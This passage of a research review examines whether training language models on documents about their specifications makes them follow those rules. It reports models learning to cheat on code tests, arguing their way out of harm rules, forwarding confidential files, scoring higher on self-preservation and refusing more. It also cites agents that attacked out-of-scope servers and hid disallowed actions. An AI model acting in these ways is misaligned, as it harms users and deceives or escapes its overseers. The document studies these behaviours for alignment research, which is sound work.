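A difference between the two groups of rules could also have played a part. A Python 4 program that breaks any of the demonstrated rules fails with an error, but a program can work without following any of the held-out ones. Lower-case "and" only produces a warning, and a programmer can multiply nested lists with a loop. The models kept getting better at problems whose reference solutions used held-out rules, but when the researchers read the programs, they found that nearly all of them worked around those rules. The rising success rate had at first looked like evidence that the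 models were using them. In the same way, a developer who checked only whether Tern had freed enough disk space would not learn whether it had asked first.

GLM retained more of the rules when it was trained on more documents. A version trained on 40 million tokens instead of 200 million used the held-out rules in 41% of cases before the examples and 11% after 1,024 examples. It kept about a quarter of what it had learned, while the 200-million-token version kept about two thirds.

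The documents also helped with one of the demonstrated rules. In Python 4, a programmer has to state how many bytes a variable needs. GLM did so in 9% of cases after 1,024 examples alone, 31% after the documents alone and 66% after both. By the interaction formula, combining them added about 27 points beyond their separate effects in GLM and 47 in the larger Gemma. Documents may therefore be most useful for rules that a developer also demonstrates, when the model learns little from the demonstrations alone.

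#### Practice with an interpreter

Baines and colleagues also used RL to train a version of the larger Gemma that could reason and run its code. Use of the held-out rules rose this time but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. The model had started from a low level. It was a graft that could not solve any Python 4 problems until the researchers fine-tuned it on 512 examples. This is the one case in which practising some rules seemed to increase the use of others, and the effect was fairly weak.

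### Whether a better recipe would help

Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected their results. Four controls for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma differed only in the amount of ordinary text in their training, yet after ambiguous fine-tuning they followed the charter in 26%, 32%, 40% and 43% of choices, with no consistent relation to the amount of text. Variation this large could explain several of the smaller effects, but not a fall from 90% to 13%, especially since opposing examples had similar effects at every model size where the charter documents had worked.

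The training recipe is a bigger uncertainty. The researchers relied on published methods and expect leading developers to have better ones, and small choices seem to matter. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), early models reliably stated their implanted beliefs when questioned but often did not use them in tasks. To make the beliefs easier for the models to draw on, the researchers removed ordinary text from the training mixture and dropped the tag that usually begins each document. Half of the midtraining text in Dispatch was ordinary text, so its documents may have had less influence than they could have. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suspect the training settings explain why their method worked at one model size but not reliably at others.

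Dispatch is also artificial, which could make documents look less effective than they are. The charter is arbitrary, and nothing a model learned in pretraining favors giving the run to the crew with more deferrals, whereas a rule against blackmail fits ideas about honesty and harm that the model has already learned. The example answers also gave no reasons, and reasons appeared to matter a great deal in Anthropic's experiments.

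Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence is too limited to be confident that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they accept that it can improve a training pipeline under favourable conditions. They also cite *Constitutional Midtraining* by Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), an experiment with a specification less arbitrary than the charter. By their account, training on documents about a constitution had good effects in several settings, but the effects were weaker when a model had to withstand active pressure, or conflict after supervised fine-tuning.

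## When later training rewards breaking the rules

The benefit of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through RL that rewarded harmlessness, whereas a 2% share of opposing examples cancelled most of the Dispatch charter's effect. A developer can also accidentally reward a model consistently for breaking a rule. If Tern earns points for freeing disk space quickly and the score doesn't depend on whether it asked first, RL will favour the attempts in which it didn't ask.

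Khursheed and colleagues studied this kind of conflict in gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They first trained it on their five-rule constitutions. Besides the preferences for America and for six cheeses, the rules require honesty and forbid gaming an evaluation or helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the models for breaking either the harm rule or the evaluation rule.

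In two recent incidents, models broke rules they knew. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that the targets were simulated.

### What the models learned first

The researchers followed the document training with two more stages. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, the original model answered questions with the constitution in its instructions, and the researchers trained on those answers with the constitution removed from the instructions. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, a Claude model rewarded answers that were helpful and broke no rule.

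Besides adopting the preferences for American companies and the listed cheeses, the trained models became harder to trick. The original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of disguised harmful requests, while the trained models did so for at most 1.4%. They also cheated less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly writing tasks whose grading can be exploited, such as a thank-you note that scores higher the more often it uses words like "grateful". On a software repair test that a model can pass only by cheating, they cheated about as often as the original.

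Scores on the agentic misalignment test did not improve. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of runs, compared with 3.7% for the model with the patriotic constitution, 6.5% for the one with bare rules and 9.6% for the assigned-rules model, whose rules bind because the constitution assigns them. No model used blackmail, and nearly all the harmful actions were leaks. In one case, the agent had the goal of serving Chinese interests, and someone asked it to send confidential technical files to an outside address. The original model declined because sending trade secrets might violate policy, but the assigned-rules model forwarded the files.

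The training may have caused some of these leaks. Khursheed and colleagues discarded SFT examples in which the model reasoned from OpenAI's built-in policies instead of the constitution, and none of the constitution's five rules covers confidential information. The training could therefore have weakened a protection that the constitution did not replace. They did not test this explanation, but it suggests that a short specification can be risky when it leaves out good habits the model already has.

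### Rewarding harmful answers

The researchers next used RL to reward the models for answering disguised harmful requests, while still penalising harmful answers to the same requests stated plainly. They measured the share of new disguised requests that received a seriously harmful answer.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
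| Trained on a constitution | 1.4% at most | 60% | 85–91% |
| Trained on a constitution without the harm rule | 0.3–0.7% | 59% | – |
| Trained on a constitution, which the reward still supports on other requests | 1.4% at most | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Training on the constitution slowed the change but did not prevent it. Halfway through the later training, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests, compared with 82% for the original model, and by the end the difference had almost disappeared. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on all the other requests slowed the change further. Part of this effect came from the reward itself, because it also limited the original model's harmful answers to 67% of the requests after 60 steps.

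A model trained on the bare-rules constitution without its rule against harm resisted just as well, so that rule was apparently not what slowed the models down. One possible reason for the resistance is that all the constitution-trained models rarely gave harmful answers at the start, which left RL fewer of them to reinforce. Starting behavior also mattered in Berglund and colleagues' film-review experiment, where the model that never happened to write in German never received the bonus for it.

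Even ordinary RL undid some of the training. When the researchers replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless ones, the rate of harmful answers on the test still rose to about the original model's 8%.

Putting the constitution back into the instructions after 60 steps reduced harmful answers in all 12 models tested. Most of the effect of the RL remained, however, so forgetting the rules can't fully explain it.

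### Arguing that a rule does not apply

The models reason in writing before they answer, and Khursheed and colleagues had another language model classify that reasoning. By the end of training, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that argued their rules did not apply. In one case, the reasoning described a shiv as "just a small weapon". After the same RL, the original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all.

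Models that have learned rules naturally mention them more often, but this does not fully explain the difference. The researchers also separately examined the harmful answers that a model gave after reasoning that the request was harmful or asking itself whether to answer. Among these, the constitution-trained models interpreted a rule narrowly enough to exclude the request in about 72% of cases, compared with 25% for the original model.

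The SFT examples had taught the models to consult their constitution before answering. The later RL scored only the final answers, so it reinforced any reasoning that led to a harmful answer, including a check of the rules that ended with "this isn't covered". If that is how the habit arose, Tern could likewise learn to consult its file rule and then decide that temporary files don't count.

This reasoning is at least visible, and the researchers suggest that a monitor could look for it during training. But frequent references to the constitution don't show that a model is following it. Baines and colleagues similarly found that their models quoted the charter and then chose the more profitable crew.

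### Rewarding cheating on code

For the other test, Khursheed and colleagues trained the assigned-rules and patriotic models, but not the bare-rules one, on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. They then gave the models problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating.

The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The assigned-rules model reached 52% on average and the patriotic model 13%, but results varied so much between repeated runs that the researchers do not count the patriotic model's lower rate as a real difference. After RL on coding tasks that were not designed to be exploitable, the rates were only 0.5% and 6.4%, so most of the cheating came from the reward rather than from further practice at coding.

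The researchers also tried adding questions about the constitution to each training step, with rewards for following it. The questions made up about a quarter of the training text and some were about gaming a metric, but the models cheated on code as much as before. The questions did reduce cheating on School of Reward Hacks, whose tasks are closer to ordinary conversation. The models cheated on 26% and 24% of those tasks, compared with 37% for both when the researchers added ordinary chat instead. The Dispatch models similarly gave good answers about the charter in conversation but ignored it when they filled in dockets.

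The constitution-trained models kept some resistance on tasks unlike those in the RL. After the coding RL, they still cheated about half as often as the original model on School of Reward Hacks. RL that rewarded harmful answers made the original model lie more under pressure but barely changed how often the constitution-trained models lied. But it increased harmful actions on the agentic misalignment test in every model, so the harm spread beyond the kinds of requests that were rewarded.

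AI monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats on one of the two coding benchmarks, but there was no clear difference on the tasks where every model cheated.

### How much credit the documents deserve

Every constitution-trained model went through the documents, SFT and RL. Khursheed and colleagues did not repeat the hostile training on a model that had skipped only the documents, so their results don't show whether the documents caused the slower learning of harmful answers, the remaining resistance on School of Reward Hacks, or the habit of arguing rules away. The SFT examples seem at least as likely as the documents to have caused that habit.

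The researchers began the harmful-request training from two points, before and after the last stage of the earlier training, in which RL rewarded following the constitution. Harmful answers reached similar levels from both, so the RL apparently added little protection, although it lasted only 60 steps.

A different RL programme had better results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements that persisted under adversarial pressure (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). Khursheed and colleagues note that those models also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a baseline trained with equal computing power. The two projects differ in too many ways to show which part of the training caused the better results.

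### Whether the reasons for a rule matter

The reasons given in the three constitutions had made little difference to behaviour before the hostile RL, but rewarding the model for breaking the rules is a harder test of those reasons. According to the assigned-rules constitution, a rule is just as binding when the model cannot see its point, and only OpenAI can make exceptions. According to the patriotic constitution, America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, and a harmful answer would damage that trust.

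After 60 steps of harmful-request training, the models for the three constitutions gave harmful answers between 55% and 64% of the time on average. They also used similar arguments to get around the rule, and did so about equally often. In response to one request about using stolen credit cards, the assigned-rules model wrote that this was a "non-lethal crime", the patriotic model that the user was "just asking for an analysis", and the bare-rules model that the crime involved no violence.

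The assigned-rules constitution was written to rule out arguments for exceptions, but its model instead decided that the request fell outside the rule. All three constitutions forbid helping with "serious harm", and a model under pressure can argue about what counts as serious. More precise wording might have helped more than any of the reasons given for the rule.

The assigned-rules model did better in one variant, in which a judge applied the constitution only to requests in plain form. It gave harmful answers to 25–31% of the disguised requests, compared with 53–65% for the patriotic model and 45–58% for the bare-rules model. This advantage did not appear in the other tests, so it may be an accident of the model's single training run.

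There is also some evidence that the patriotic model had not derived its rules from patriotism. When the researchers ran RL without the disguised harmful requests on the patriotic and assigned-rules models, the preference for the listed cheeses stayed at 90% or higher in every run, while the preference for American companies ended anywhere between 19% and 89%. If the taste in cheese had depended on loyalty to America, the two preferences would probably have fallen together. These ranges combine both constitutions, so the evidence is weak.

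#### Two different tests of explanations

Li and colleagues tested models after training on the specification, with no further training, and found that they made fewer excuses when the specification explained its rules. Khursheed and colleagues looked for differences after RL had rewarded hundreds of successful excuses. The experiments therefore tested different things, even though their results seem to contradict each other. An explanation could easily stop a model from inventing an excuse on its own but not from making excuses once RL rewards them.

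The reasons were different too. In the patriotic constitution, most of the reasons against causing harm concern the reputation of American AI. They give a model little reason to refuse when nobody would find out, whereas the victim's suffering is a reason to refuse whether or not anyone finds out. A fairer comparison would train two copies of one model, one on each of Li and colleagues' specifications, and then give both the same hostile RL.

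Developers also give reasons to help models handle situations that the rules don't cover. In passages of its constitution quoted by *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic says that rules are predictable and easy to check but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt to new ones. On this argument, reasons should help most where no rule applies. Suppose Tern is about to move files into a folder that the system empties every night. Its rule doesn't mention moving files, but an agent taught that people often can't recover lost files should be able to infer that it ought to ask first. The tests with disguised requests do not measure this ability, because the harm rule plainly covered most of those requests.

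Kutasov and colleagues' evidence that reasons help comes from transcripts in which the model weighed its obligations before it acted. Khursheed and colleagues' SFT examples also showed the model reasoning about its rules, whichever constitution it had. All three of their models therefore practised deliberating, and only the content of the justification varied. Their finding that this content made little difference is compatible with a large benefit from practising deliberation.

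### Excusing the cheating in advance

Documents might still limit the damage from learning to cheat, even if they cannot prevent it. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes also misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users or sabotaging oversight, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy is inoculation prompting. The training prompt tells the model that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting, which gives the model less reason to conclude that it is a bad model in general. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists inoculation prompting among three measures that worked in an earlier Anthropic experiment.

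*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* proposes training the model, before RL begins, on documents about AIs that reward-hack but are otherwise good. Discussion of the proposal raised the risk that such documents would make cheating more salient and lead models to cheat sooner and more often.

*Shallow Beliefs* tested the idea by training Llama 3.3 70B on documents that said reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. The model accepted this claim even when the researchers argued against it. They then used RL to train both this model and a copy that had not seen the documents on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. By the end, both cheated almost every time, but the model trained on the documents had started cheating earlier and more reliably, as the critics had expected.

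The model trained on the documents also became more misaligned. On a score that averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, its four runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without the documents ended between 0.25 and 0.36. When an inoculation prompt gave the same message in place of the documents, scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an association between reward hacking and misbehaviour that the model had learned in pretraining.

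Documents did shape what the model learned when they introduced a new association. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to answer ethical questions with consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results. Neither these documents nor the RL had much effect alone, but a model trained on both gave consequentialist reasons much more often. The cheese experiments were looking for this same interaction, and here it appeared after RL as well as after supervised fine-tuning.

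The researchers conclude that documents at this scale can create associations but cannot override strong ones. That is plausible, but they compared only one example of each, and the two outcomes were quite different. Giving another kind of reason for an ethical answer is a smaller change than refraining from blackmail.

### Confining bad behaviour to a marked context

O'Brien and colleagues had more success. Their documents about a quarantine mode cut harmful advice outside the mode from 49% to 21% and broader misalignment from 41% to 17%. This may be partly because the token marking the mode was in the prompt throughout the bad training. The documents gave the token a meaning, and its presence in the prompt indicated when that meaning applied. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the model had to recall the excuse without any such cue. The token was also invented, so the documents had no earlier associations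 to override.

The documents did not remove the bad behaviour. With the token in the prompt, misalignment rose to about the level of a model that had never trained on them. The protection therefore depends on how well the model keeps the two contexts apart, and related words were enough to weaken the separation:

| Mode named in the prompt | Harmful advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
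| "Sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine", without the token | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, none of these prompts produced harmful advice. The leak from "sandbox" is a particular problem for a coding agent, because developers often run agents in sandboxes and may well say so in the prompt. In the models trained with RL, even a prompt that negated the quarantine instruction often brought the bad behaviour back, though this varied widely between runs.

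Documents containing examples of an AI misbehaving in quarantine mode worked better than documents that only described the mode, although the descriptions also helped. The comparison slightly favours the examples, because the researchers had 262 million tokens of documents with examples and only 140 million of descriptions, so they had to repeat the descriptions more often to fill the same training budget.

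The method did not transfer reliably to other model sizes. At 550 billion parameters, the broader tests showed less misalignment, but harmful advice did not decrease noticeably. Documents about harmless quirks also worked about as well as documents about misconduct. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the training only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so a developer might have to find new settings for each model.

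Inoculation prompting is simpler than training on documents, and it worked at least as well after supervised fine-tuning. The documents did better in one RL experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. There, the model trained on the full mixture of unsafe topics stayed well behaved outside quarantine mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

That advantage disappeared when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, such as ending each sentence with a particular word. Inoculation prompting then did better. Adding similar instructions to the test questions also brought back some of the misbehaviour in the models trained on documents, apparently because the formatting had become another cue for bad advice. It hardly affected the models trained with inoculation prompting.

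O'Brien and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and OpenAI found that the effects of its own documents disappeared in tests with agents. To use either the documents or the prompt, a developer must also know which stage of training contains the bad data. The developer may discover that a coding task is exploitable only after the model has learned to exploit it.

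## Documents compared with other ways of training in a specification

Instead of writing documents about a specification, a developer can put the specification in the prompt, train the model to reason from it, or reward answers that fit it. Researchers have mostly tested these methods separately, but the Qwen experiments compared demonstrations with and without documents. The documents helped one model a great deal and the other very little.

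### What developers disclose

Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to generate synthetic data, including material that helps Claude learn and understand the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. The material for learning the constitution probably resembles the documents that Kutasov and colleagues tested, but Anthropic's announcement does not include the amounts of data or the stages at which each kind is used.

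Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, replacing an earlier list of principles with long explanations, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an account of the behaviour the company wants, and omits most of how the company produces that behaviour. OpenAI says that different parts of the Spec often need different training techniques. For making good behaviour generalise, it names only deliberative alignment, which it says helps but is not a complete solution. The article doesn't mention training on documents about the Spec, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained its released models on any.

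Google DeepMind has tried documents on Gemini 3 Flash, but an experiment does not reveal how a company trains the models it releases.

OpenAI also explains why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions, and it can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec. No training process covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. Training on documents is meant to help with the last two problems, but it has most often failed when other training contradicted the documents.

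### Practising the reasoning

Guan and others at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise it, the method uses supervised training and RL, both guided by a written safety specification, to teach a model to reason through that specification before it answers.

A training example for Tern could start with a request to free some disk space. In its written reasoning, Tern would then recall the file rule, note that the largest folder contains logs the user may need, and conclude that it has to ask. The prompt would not contain the rule, so Tern would have to learn to supply it. Khursheed and colleagues used similar SFT examples.

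The loss then directly rewards bringing up the rule when the model makes a decision. Training on documents makes that possible but gives the model no practice at it, which may be partly why Dispatch models could explain the charter and still ignore it when they assigned crews.

Deliberative alignment brings back the problem of coverage, because somebody has to choose the situations in which the model practises, though Guan and colleagues found that the training carried over to safety scenarios unlike those it used. The habit of consulting a rule can also go wrong. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned to argue their way out of following their rules.

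Developers may also find it harder to check whether the written reasoning determines the action. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model without documents or a specification for it to recite. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Given a trait and a domain, a language model wrote a difficult request and a list of criteria for a good answer.

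In one example, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The brightness is fixed in the firmware, and most of the robots are working. A good response is to find a way to avoid changing the firmware, or else to update only a few charging robots with a plan for undoing the change, and to state the remaining risk. Applying Tern's file rule takes much the same judgement.

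These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL data. A comparison model had the same amount of RL on ordinary data only. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, which covered areas including deception, reward hacking, health advice and compliance with the Model Spec. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

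The researchers also trained a version to behave well using only conversations about health. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. The training affected behaviour well outside health conversations, and the experiments with documents have produced few results like this in agents.

Another version was trained on the conversations from all the domains, but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas the version with the original rewards improved on seven. So merely including dilemmas about honesty and risk in the training data did not help. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, by contrast, documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects on most of the chat tests.

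One drawback was that the trained model refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is sometimes right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that neither model had refused, so refusals don't explain the improvement. The gains were smaller on the 16 tests based on real user traffic, averaging 3.6 points.

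The trained model was also harder to corrupt. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser cut its average score on five health tests from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The evidence about harmful fine-tuning is weaker. After training on bad medical advice, the trained model's scores on three broader alignment tests fell by 0.07 to 0.16, while another model's fell by 0.27 to 0.46. Khursheed and colleagues describe this as a comparison at equal computing power, but the other model had not been through any RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

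Jagadeesh and colleagues did no synthetic document fine-tuning before the RL, so documents are not necessary for broad improvement. Nobody has tested whether they would have improved the results further. They might help most with unusual rules. Rewarding caution could make Tern careful with files in general, but Tern might never happen to treat overwriting a file as deletion, and so never earn a reward for it, unless it had first been told to. Descriptions served this purpose in the film-review experiment.

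### The constitution in the prompt or in the weights

The closest comparison between prompting and training is in *Constitutional adapters*. The researchers left the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, unchanged and trained small additions to them. One kind, a low-rank adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

B has only four columns and A four rows, so the adapter has about 213,000 parameters. The number α sets the adapter's strength. It is 1 during training, and a developer can change it later without retraining. The researchers also trained steering vectors, which leave the weights unchanged and add a learned direction to the model's internal activity at every token.

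About 40 million of the 45 million training tokens were stories about AI characters who follow the constitution, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant gives careful advice. Both demonstrate the behaviour instead of discussing a specification, so the experiment compares putting a constitution in the prompt with training on examples derived from it. It provides little evidence about training on descriptive documents. The researchers also removed every mention of Claude and Anthropic from the text the model learned to predict, so the model could not have improved by learning facts about Claude. The results therefore fit the expectation account better than the self-knowledge account.

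The researchers prompted the model with either a paragraph telling it to refuse harmful requests or a shortened constitution of about 7,700 tokens. They trained the control models on text based on the handbook of careful work, which has no ethical content. The table shows how often the model leaked information in the agentic misalignment test, how often it refused harmless requests that sound alarming, and how often it made the right tool call. Ranges cover three training runs.

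| | Leaked information | Refused harmless requests | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 39% | 5% | 78% |
| Safety paragraph in prompt | 41% | 10% | 77% |
| Shortened constitution in prompt | 21% | 13% | 72% |
| Handbook adapter | 39–44% | 6–13% | 65–74% |
| Constitution adapter | 0–4% | 17–31% | 54–67% |
| Handbook steering vector | 12–20% | 3–4% | 45% |
| Constitution steering vector | 1–2% | 21–29% | 49–50% |

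Putting the constitution in the prompt roughly halved leaking, and the constitution adapter almost eliminated it. The handbook adapter had no such effect, so the ethical content of the text must have mattered.

The steering vector results are harder to interpret. The handbook vector cut leaking by half or more despite having no ethical content, but it also damaged tool use the most. The test counts a leak only when the model makes the tool call that sends the information, so a model that is bad at using tools will leak less. Google DeepMind had warned that lost skills can look like good behaviour, and that may have happened here.

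Damaged tool use cannot explain the adapters' success. In one pair of runs, the handbook and constitution adapters lost similar amounts on tool use (13 and 12 points), but the handbook adapter leaked as often as the original model, while the constitution adapter leaked in only 3.5% of its responses.

The constitution adapters still make the model a much worse agent. On a programming benchmark, they cut the pass rate from 46% to between 19% and 24%, while putting the constitution in the prompt lowered it by about one point. Few developers would accept the adapters' drop in Tern. The researchers tried subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter to remove what the model had learned from the style of the synthetic text. The model then better resisted users who work towards a harmful request over many turns, but its programming pass rate only recovered to between 24% and 27%.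 Lowering α reduces refusals but also weakens protection against harmful requests somewhat. The researchers did not repeat the leaking or tool tests at lower strengths.

The versions trained on the constitution text did worse than the original model on one measure, self-preservation. In automated audits scored from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the original model scored 2.0 and the trained versions scored between 3.1 and 4.1. The audits used only ten scenarios, so the size of the change is uncertain. The stories describe AI characters' inner experience and show them setting boundaries, which may have encouraged the model to protect itself. Anyone who trains on similar stories should probably check for this effect.

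#### When the prompt is far away

A prompt can also lose its effect as the context grows, which matters for agents that work on long tasks. The researchers put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 history of the horse between the system prompt and a harmful request. The longer the text, the less the prompt protected the model, until the model did worse with the prompt than without it. The constitution adapters and steering vectors kept working, probably because a model attends less to instructions far back in the context, whereas an adapter affects every token.

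When Tern has to decide whether to delete an old configuration file, its instructions could easily be 50,000 tokens back. But this experiment used harmful user requests, not agent tasks, and a developer could repeat the file rule whenever Tern is about to delete something.

The comparison may also overstate the advantage of training. A larger model might make better use of a long prompt, and the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in the three other model families the researchers tried. They trained the adapters on the base model and then attached them to the finished assistant, so the adapters did not go through RL. In most of the experiments with documents, later training eroded the effect.

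### Testing released models against their specifications

One could also judge these methods by how well released models follow their own specifications. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted rules from Claude's constitution and the Model Spec and kept those that an assistant could follow or break in a single response. They wrote four prompts for each rule, from a plain request to one that puts the model under pressure, and had a Claude model judge the replies.

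On the strict rules, those with wording such as "must", Claude Haiku 4.5 broke its own constitution in none of 88 replies and a Claude Sonnet model did so in three of 87. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec in 58 of 160. It would be easy to credit Anthropic's training on its constitution for this difference, but the rest of the results don't support that:

- The Claude models also followed OpenAI's rules better than GPT-4o did, breaking the strict ones about 19% of the time.
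- The constitution was the easier document. GPT-4o scored 12 points higher on it than on the Model Spec, and so did a Llama model from Meta, which has no connection to either.
- After adjustment for difficulty, no model did significantly better on its own developer's specification.

The two specifications probably overlap too much for this test to detect whether a model has learned a particular one. A model that is honest and careful, for whatever reason, will do well on both. Testing rules on which the documents disagree would be more informative, for the same reason that Baines and colleagues invented a charter that no model could have read.

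GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the version tested was 16 months older than the Model Spec it was judged against. GPT-5.5 is newer than that Spec, and on a subset of the prompts it broke 32% of the strict rules, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for the Claude models. The exact rates depend heavily on which model judges the replies. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models rescore some of the replies, GPT-4o's rate was 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other.

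In OpenAI's own evaluation, compliance with the Model Spec rises from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to changes in the Spec since it trained the older models.

Neither evaluation can show which stage of training made a model comply, because a released model has been through all of them. To find out, someone would have to compare the model with a version trained the same way except for one stage, and no such version of Claude or GPT-5.5 is public. Only the developers could make that comparison at full scale.

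High scores on single replies may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts. This judgement is about alignment training as a whole, not training on documents in particular. But Anthropic trains on its constitution at several stages, and Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have recently attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.
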